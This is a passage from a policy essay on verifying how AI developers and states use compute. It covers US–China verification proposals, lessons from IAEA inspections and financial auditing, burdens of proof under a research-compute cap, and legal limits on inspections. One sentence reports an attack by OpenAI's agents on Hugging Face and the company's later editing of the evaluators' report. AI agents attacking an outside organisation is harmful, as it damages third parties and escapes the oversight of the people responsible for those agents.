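The group needs far less bandwidth to run a model than to help train one. If each chip writes 2,000 tokens a second and a token takes four bytes, the group needs to send about one megabyte a second. To help train a 400-billion-parameter model, it would have to exchange about 800 gigabytes at each step, which would take nine days at that speed. Even if it exchanged updates 500 times less often, it would need more than 1,500 times the permitted speed. But the limit wouldn't stop the group from training a smaller model by itself. At the rate assumed earlier, 128 H100s could do about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, a sixth of the EU threshold.

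For the third goal, confidential computing could, without revealing a model's weights, show that the model being tested is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a state, and note that the science of testing models is still at an early stage.

Harack and colleagues propose that each country install simple, single-purpose verification devices in its data centres, and that the two countries create a joint data centre that both have verified. The joint data centre could analyse sensitive evidence without showing either country the other's secrets. The table shows which agreements they think states could verify.

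| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They reach the "yes" for data centres under deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that training across many small sites is almost as efficient as training at one, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. But the five-year figure is a judgement about designs, and nobody has built the whole system.

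The two papers disagree most about what is possible today. Harack and colleagues say that states can't yet verify rules about computing in data centres. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements are probably feasible even if the world needs them very soon, because inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. They are less hopeful about a trusted computing facility, the part of the plan Harack and colleagues rely on most. Inspectors could count chips next year if both governments let them in, but counting wouldn't show what the chips were doing. Harack and colleagues have the stronger case on rules about how chips are used, since those rules would cover the buildings where a military least wants foreign visitors.

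The two camps overlap. Scher is also one of Harack's co-authors, and Miles Brundage, a researcher at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, worked on both Harack's and Baker's papers. Yet the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted a panel that included Baker, Harack and Scher and found no consensus on whether verification hardware could work between states. Estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

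### The comparison with nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. Each state declares its material and the facilities that hold it, and keeps accounts of what arrives, what leaves and what remains. Inspectors compare these accounts with their own measurements and use seals and cameras between visits. If a state can't explain a discrepancy, the agency's board of 35 governments can find it in breach and refer the case to the UN Security Council.

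In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium. Samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to let the inspectors into two sites where they suspected it had stored waste from the separation, and the IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in April 1993. The inspectors had caught a false declaration, but the referral didn't end the programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

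Declarations and accounting carry over fairly well to chips. Inspectors can count chips, seal racks and compare a country's list with the manufacturer's sales. According to the UN board, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so there are few factories to watch. That advantage may shrink. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s while it built up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to verify an inventory of Chinese-made chips.

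Nuclear accounts also have gaps. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. The agency therefore doesn't rely on accounting alone at such plants, and Baker and colleagues likewise wouldn't rely on a single layer of verification.

The comparison with nuclear material fails when inspectors need to know what the chips have done. Inspectors who measure plutonium badly can normally measure it again, but they can't go back and measure an hour of chip time. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect on swabs years later, while a chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that answered customers' questions. Late discovery is also more harmful with AI, because a state can copy a finished model to a hundred places within hours.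 A compute limit that was safe when the treaty was signed may not stay safe, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, whereas the amount of material a bomb needs changes little.

Referring breaches to the UN Security Council is the part of the IAEA's system that would work least well for AI compute. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites they volunteer. Both can also veto action by the Security Council. A system copied from the IAEA would therefore have no obvious way to deal with a breach by either country.

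Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent. Harack and colleagues say new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. The next year, in the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites, so both sides learned how well the methods worked before they had to depend on them.

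### Test sites

Nothing like that experiment exists for AI, but two companies have begun smaller trials. The engineering firm Amodo describes both in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is building a pilot system that uses network taps and recomputation to check the computations run on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It is also working on power analysis and ways to prove that a chip's memory has been wiped.

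The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This is a good arrangement because Lucid would otherwise be evaluating its own work. But the description comes from the companies themselves, gives no results and doesn't name the government funding the team.

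Neither project has yet shown that a verifier could check a whole data centre if a state resisted. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, many of the methods aren't ready for large-scale use, and existing confidential computing is generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, which need several terabytes of memory. An obvious next step would be to let American engineers attack equipment that Chinese engineers trust, and vice versa.

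### The US–China talks

American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade talks in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called this the countries' first AI dialogue, although their officials had also met about AI in Geneva in May 2024. After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

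Describing the agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and he mentioned the incident channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He didn't list compute verification, and neither sharing testing practices nor running an incident channel requires one country to count the other's chips.

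Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said afterwards that they would establish "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when negotiations would start. Public accounts don't make clear whether the new dialogue held its own session by the November deadline.

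Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Such an agreement would be very hard to check. It belongs with the rules on AI-enabled weapons that Harack and colleagues rate as least verifiable, and a complete list of a country's chips wouldn't show whether an officer had approved a strike. A limit on large training runs would be easier to verify, but it doesn't appear to have been on an official agenda by early December 2026.

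Chips have come up mainly as something Washington can withhold. The Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it, according to Global Times. Such controls make a chip inventory harder to negotiate. An honest Chinese list would include any smuggled chips, which would show American officials where their controls had failed and whom to punish. Unless the United States promised not to use the list that way, China would have a reason to omit those chips even if it meant to obey every limit on training. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle tariff cuts and a trade truce.

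## Who should decide, and on what evidence?

A treaty on compute may be years away, but the American companies that signed the White House accord agreed on 3 December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). CNA doesn't mention compute, but a company could ask the same auditor to check its compute claims. The table compares this arrangement with three others.

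| Who decides | Who pays | Who can compel evidence | Who is liable for an error | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor chosen by the company | The company | Nobody; the contract sets the access | The auditor, to its client, up to any limit in the contract | Nobody, though the company can change auditors |
| Private verifier accredited by government | The company, directly or through a levy | The verifier, if the law makes access compulsory | The verifier, which can also lose its accreditation | The company, to the accrediting body and then a court |
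| Agency that rules on filed evidence | Taxpayers, or companies through a levy | The agency | Usually nobody, because governments are largely immune from damages for such decisions | The company, to a court |
| Court | Both sides and taxpayers | Either side, with the judge's backing | Nobody, though a higher court can correct the error | Whoever loses |

These entries describe the usual position in the United States, and a new law could change most of them.

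### Auditors that companies choose

A company can hire its own auditor within weeks, without waiting for a law. But the outside evaluators who test AI models already work this way, and they have no uniform rules, little power over the companies and potential conflicts of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Most are small non-profits, and nobody has settled who should fund them or how much access they should get, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

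Companies also influence what evaluators publish. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by its new evaluators, and that OpenAI usually removes confidential information. When outside researchers reported on the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, though the researchers said their main conclusions remained.

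That autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, a compute auditor would need employees to explain the job logs, and they will explain less if they fear for their jobs.

### What financial auditing shows

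Listed companies have paid their own auditors for generations. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, and a year later Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise auditors.

The board registers audit firms, writes standards, inspects the largest firms every year and can fine or ban them. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds it, so no single client controls its budget. The company still pays its auditor, but independent directors must hire the auditor. The auditor may not sell the same client most kinds of consulting, and the partner in charge must change every five years. Auditors can appeal the board's penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court.

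Supervision hasn't made the audits reliable. The board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They deliberately choose riskier audits, and a deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, though the accounts may still be correct. Still, these rates are high for a profession with detailed standards and more than 20 years of inspections, both of which compute auditors would lack at the start.

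Studies disagree about whether consulting fees made American auditors more lenient. An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat gives clearer evidence about conflicts of interest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories that normally chose and paid their own auditors. For about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old rules reported many readings just below the legal limit when true emissions were above it. Those under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one helped.

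All three changes would suit compute audits, although random assignment needs several qualified auditors and AI has few. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rapid growth in the number of auditors, credible oversight and clear liability rules. It also proposes graded assurance levels, so that readers know how much an audit can establish. An audit based on the company's logs could then get a lower grade than one in which the auditors also counted the chips.

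In *Verifying The Stack* (2026), the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal calls for a permanent role for outside overseers. The firm discloses that it helped build one of the systems the paper cites, and it leaves open questions about accreditation, conflicts of interest and liability for others to settle. That is sensible, because firms that hope to sell audits shouldn't write the rules for them.

Financial auditors already check a rough breakdown of compute use. Anthropic's prospectus separates the cost of serving customers from its other compute costs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Accounting rules require that split because it affects the company's profit margin. They don't require a split between safety and capabilities, so auditors have no reason to check one.

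### Agencies and courts

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) draw on audit regimes in nine industries to recommend that public bodies take part directly when the information is sensitive and claims are expensive to verify, and that private firms under public oversight do the more established kinds of audit. Checking compute allocation involves both kinds of work. Comparing logs with bills is ordinary auditing, but deciding what a project is for may require reading a company's most valuable code.

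An agency can demand that code, but it needs staff who can understand it. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. IFP had earlier recommended a staff of 184 and would place some of them inside the leading companies.

American agencies are also limited in how they can punish companies. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant has a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks fines for securities fraud. An agency that wanted to fine a company for a fraudulent compute claim might therefore have to sue, but it would have more freedom to decide whether the company had met the conditions for its next training run.

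Courts are good at testing witnesses and forcing both sides to produce documents, but they are slow. If a company reported its compute every two weeks and a lawsuit took two years, the company would file about 50 more reports before the judgment. Courts therefore suit appeals and fraud cases better than routine review.

In finance, the company makes the claim, a private auditor checks it, public bodies supervise the auditor and pursue false statements, and courts hear appeals. The same division looks best for compute, except that an agency should assign the verifier.

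### Has anyone proposed a full procedure?

No published proposal seems to cover every step from filing a compute claim to appealing the result. Dean and Larsen come closest. They specify what the company would publish, including discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and they want a legal penalty for false reports. But they don't say who would rule on a disputed figure, or how a company could answer or appeal.

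Other proposals each cover one part of the problem. Lifland wants outside auditors with government support. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* would have inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential reports on catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, not on compute. In 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on technology policy, recommended federal guidelines for AI auditors and consequences for unfounded claims. The European Union has a working procedure, but it applies only to a training compute threshold.

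The eight steps below combine ideas from these proposals, financial auditing and the EU's rules. Nobody has proposed or tested them as a set, and the time limits are only illustrations.

1. *Filing.* The company files its chip inventory, its compute shares, its definitions and its estimated error, and a senior executive signs. Definitions are essential. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, examined 61 public claims by 12 AI developers and could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released alongside.
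2. *Evidence.* The verifier gets the job logs and collects bills and power records directly from suppliers. If the company withholds records for some of its chip time, the agency counts that time as capabilities research.
3. *Confidential review.* The verifier works on the company's premises, examines the largest jobs and draws a random sample of the rest. The agency can inspect the verifier's working papers.
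4. *Reply.* The company sees the draft finding and the evidence behind it, apart from whistleblowers' names and other companies' secrets. It has two weeks to answer.
5. *Finding.* The agency rules that the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is insufficient, and gives its reasons.
6. *Publication.* The public sees the shares, the margin of error and the finding. Project details stay in the confidential file.
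7. *Appeal.* The company can appeal to a panel that took no part in the decision, and then to a court. Limits on its computing stay in force during the appeal, while fines wait.
8. *Sanction.* An honest mistake leads to a correction, a breach of the cap to a lower cap in the next period, and a deliberate falsehood to a fine or prosecution.

Companies could try the first three steps before any law requires them. Dean and Larsen argue that regulators could write rules faster if companies had already built and stress-tested a disclosure process.

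### A report of 18% under a 20% cap

Suppose a company may use at most 20% of its compute for capabilities research. It reports 18%, and the verifier agrees, with an audit error of three percentage points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 21%.

The company passes if the regulator must prove a breach, because most of that range is within the cap. It fails if it must prove compliance, because the range includes 21%. The company did the same work in both cases, but the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question.

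The result also depends on the standard of proof, which is how sure the decision-maker has to be. If the three points are a 95% margin and the error is bell-shaped, the chance that the true share exceeds 20% is about 10%. Even with the burden of proof, a company would pass easily if it only had to show that it had more likely than not complied. It would fail only if the rule required near-certainty.

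The table shows how the burden and the standard combine, using the same margin of error.

| How sure the decision-maker must be | Company proves compliance with an estimate of | Regulator proves a breach with an estimate of |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Below 20% | Above 20% |
| 75% sure | 19% or less | 21% or more |
| 97.5% sure | 17% or less | 23% or more |

American civil courts normally use the first standard. They require "clear and convincing" evidence in more serious matters. They don't assign that standard a number, but 75% is a reasonable illustration. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

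Whoever carries the burden of proof has a reason to make the audit more precise. Under the strictest standard, a company that had to prove compliance could use up to 17% of its compute for capabilities research if the audit had a three-point error, and 18.5% if better records halved that error. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, the difference is 15,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $260 million a year at $2 an hour each. If the regulator had to prove a breach to the same standard, poor records would help the company, because a larger error would let it use more compute before the regulator could prove a breach.

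It therefore makes sense to assign the burden of proof according to the consequence. The company should have to show compliance before it starts another large training run, since it holds the records and can keep better ones. The regulator should have to prove a breach before it punishes anyone. At 18%, the company might have to supply more evidence before its next run, but it would not be fined.

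A law could avoid much of this argument by applying the cap to the audited figure instead of the true share. The company would then pass at 18%. A legislature that wanted to be nearly certain that the true share was no more than 20% could set the audited cap at 17%.

The 10% estimate assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. But a company trying to stay under a cap will tend to resolve doubtful labels in its own favour, so the real chance of a breach is probably higher. The agency should also rule on disputed research labels before anyone calculates the margin, because these disputes aren't random errors either.

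### When a check fails and nobody knows why

Suppose a verifier recomputes part of a training run and gets a different result. A hardware fault may have flipped a bit, the checking software may have a bug, or the company may have lied about the job. Honest companies will soon refuse to take part if the regulator treats every mismatch as cheating, but if it always accepts "hardware fault" as an answer, cheats will use the same excuse. The United States and Britain made the first mistake, with much higher stakes, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they read ambiguous evidence as proof of weapons programmes that did not exist.

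Before any penalties apply, the company and the regulator should measure how often honest work fails the checks. If trials show one failure in 10,000 checks, a verifier who makes 20,000 checks in a quarter should expect about two failures from honest work. Three or more would occur by chance in about a third of quarters, but ten or more in only about one in 20,000 quarters.

The response could rise in stages:

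- *Repeat the check.* The verifier reruns the job on different hardware. If the result now matches, the verifier records a fault.
- *Ask for an explanation.* If it fails again, the company has ten days to supply the machine's error records, and the verifier samples more jobs from the same chips and dates.
- *Inspect.* If the records don't explain the mismatch, inspectors visit, secure the affected machines and interview the engineers separately.
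- *Rule.* The agency finds a fault or a breach, or records the cause as unknown.

Even a failure rate within the normal range deserves some attention, because a cheat who knew the range could try to stay inside it. The verifier should check whether the failures cluster in one team's jobs or in the weeks before a new model appears, since random faults would be unlikely to follow either pattern.

The agency also needs a way to deal with lost computing time when nobody can prove the cause. It could count unexplained hours as capabilities research. If the company in the example lost the logs for 0.5% of its compute, its reported share would rise from 18% to at most 18.5%. The company would lose some room under the cap without anyone accusing it of lying, and a real accident would do it little harm. A company that kept losing logs could face a separate penalty for poor records, which wouldn't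 require proof of intent.

### Trade secrets and constitutional limits

Companies will object that competitors could learn from their disclosures. IFP considers the concern manageable, because most leading companies probably already know the general technical facts, and because the public has a strong interest in how far these companies have automated AI research. IFP makes an exception for recent breakthroughs. Competitors could also infer from a sudden rise in a company's research share that a large run has begun, so the agency might delay publishing the figures by a few months.

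American law gives confidential filings a fair amount of protection. Agencies can refuse public requests for confidential commercial information, and federal employees who leak trade secrets can go to prison. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses company data it promised to keep confidential.

The Fourth Amendment limits inspections because it covers searches of businesses as well as homes. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. They can get one without evidence of a violation by showing that they chose the site under a neutral plan, and regular compute inspections could follow such a plan. Demands for records are easier to justify, but under a 2015 ruling a business must normally have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before it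 faces a penalty for refusing. Companies can't refuse by claiming the right against self-incrimination, which only individuals have.

The First Amendment limits what a government can make a company say in public. Courts tend to accept rules that require companies to state plain facts in commercial settings. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. An AI company could argue that calling a project "capabilities research" is also a contested opinion. A rule that requires companies to report chip-hours and a neutral description of each large project would be legally safer, especially if the company files the details confidentially and the agency applies the labels.

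### Capture and political misuse

A regulator that depends on companies for expertise can come to serve them, a problem economists call regulatory capture. Compute accounting relied on industry expertise even before it had a regulator. When Casper and colleagues wrote their principles in 2025, the only public guidelines they knew of came from an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. An agency with its own engineers would depend less on such groups. It could also bar its staff, for a year or two, from joining any company they had reviewed.

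The opposite danger is that a government uses the procedure to punish companies it dislikes or help those it favours. A fixed rule leaves less room for this than a judgement about risk. The danger is therefore smaller under what Lifland calls unconditional pacing, such as a 10% cap on research compute that always applies, than under conditional pacing, which begins only when a risk assessment or capability test requires it.

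Published reasons and an independent appeal would make favouritism easier to expose. They offer less protection if the government also controls the appeal panel, so the final appeal should go to a court. The secret review framework under Executive Order 14409 has neither published reasons nor a known route of appeal.

### Small developers

Logging every job and undergoing regular audits cost money whatever a company's size, so they are a heavier burden for small companies. Financial regulation faced the same objection, and Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from one of the most expensive Sarbanes-Oxley requirements, an outside audit of their internal controls.

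A compute rule could exempt companies that have fewer than a set number of chips. With a limit of 1,000 H100s, an exempt company would need at least about 290 days to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, at the rate assumed earlier. A limit of 10,000 would exempt more companies, but a company just under it could reach the threshold in about a month. In either case, the agency would have to add up the chips of companies under common ownership.

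### Can competitors agree to slow down?

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) predicts that a company that slows down alone would lose customers, investors and researchers. Companies would avoid those losses by slowing down together, but an agreement to do so could break competition law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to limit research or delay products could qualify. Good intentions might not make such a promise legal, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

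A company can lawfully slow down by itself and publish audited figures without making an agreement with anyone. Companies can also generally lobby together lawfully for a law that limits them all, and if it passes, they can obey it without making an agreement among themselves.

The Defense Production Act already provides a narrower route. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims for actions taken under the agreement. It is uncertain whether a slowdown in AI research would qualify.

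Companies should send detailed, current figures on capacity to the verifier and not to one another, because competitors that exchange such figures can use them to coordinate prices. Delaying publication would also help reduce this risk.

### The Institute for Progress's criteria

The five conditions in Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, are a useful test of whether a claim procedure goes too far. They want any intervention to:

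- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- minimise any slowdown in the spread of existing AI capabilities;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
- avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

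A cap on capabilities research with full government review would struggle to meet the third condition, because it would have large downsides if the risks never appeared. It could also fail the first, because capabilities research includes plenty of harmless work. Audited disclosure without a cap does much better, because it slows nothing down and helps cautious companies prove what they have done.

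IFP recommends that companies publish a breakdown of their compute use, but it opposes requiring this by law and would limit mandatory public disclosure to risk management. This is hard to reconcile with its account of how little companies publish voluntarily, and companies with embarrassing figures have the least reason to publish them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases".

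IFP also thinks the threat of legal action may already make domestic enforcement feasible without new technology. That is plausible for large and deliberate falsehoods, which leave documents and witnesses. It wouldn't help much with honest mistakes, such as a reported figure of 18% that is off by three percentage points.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's capacity to act later. For compute claims, the government could begin by training and accrediting verifiers, running confidential trials with volunteer companies, and measuring how often honest reports fail verification. It could do this before deciding whether to limit anyone's research, and any later cap would then be based on a measured margin of error.
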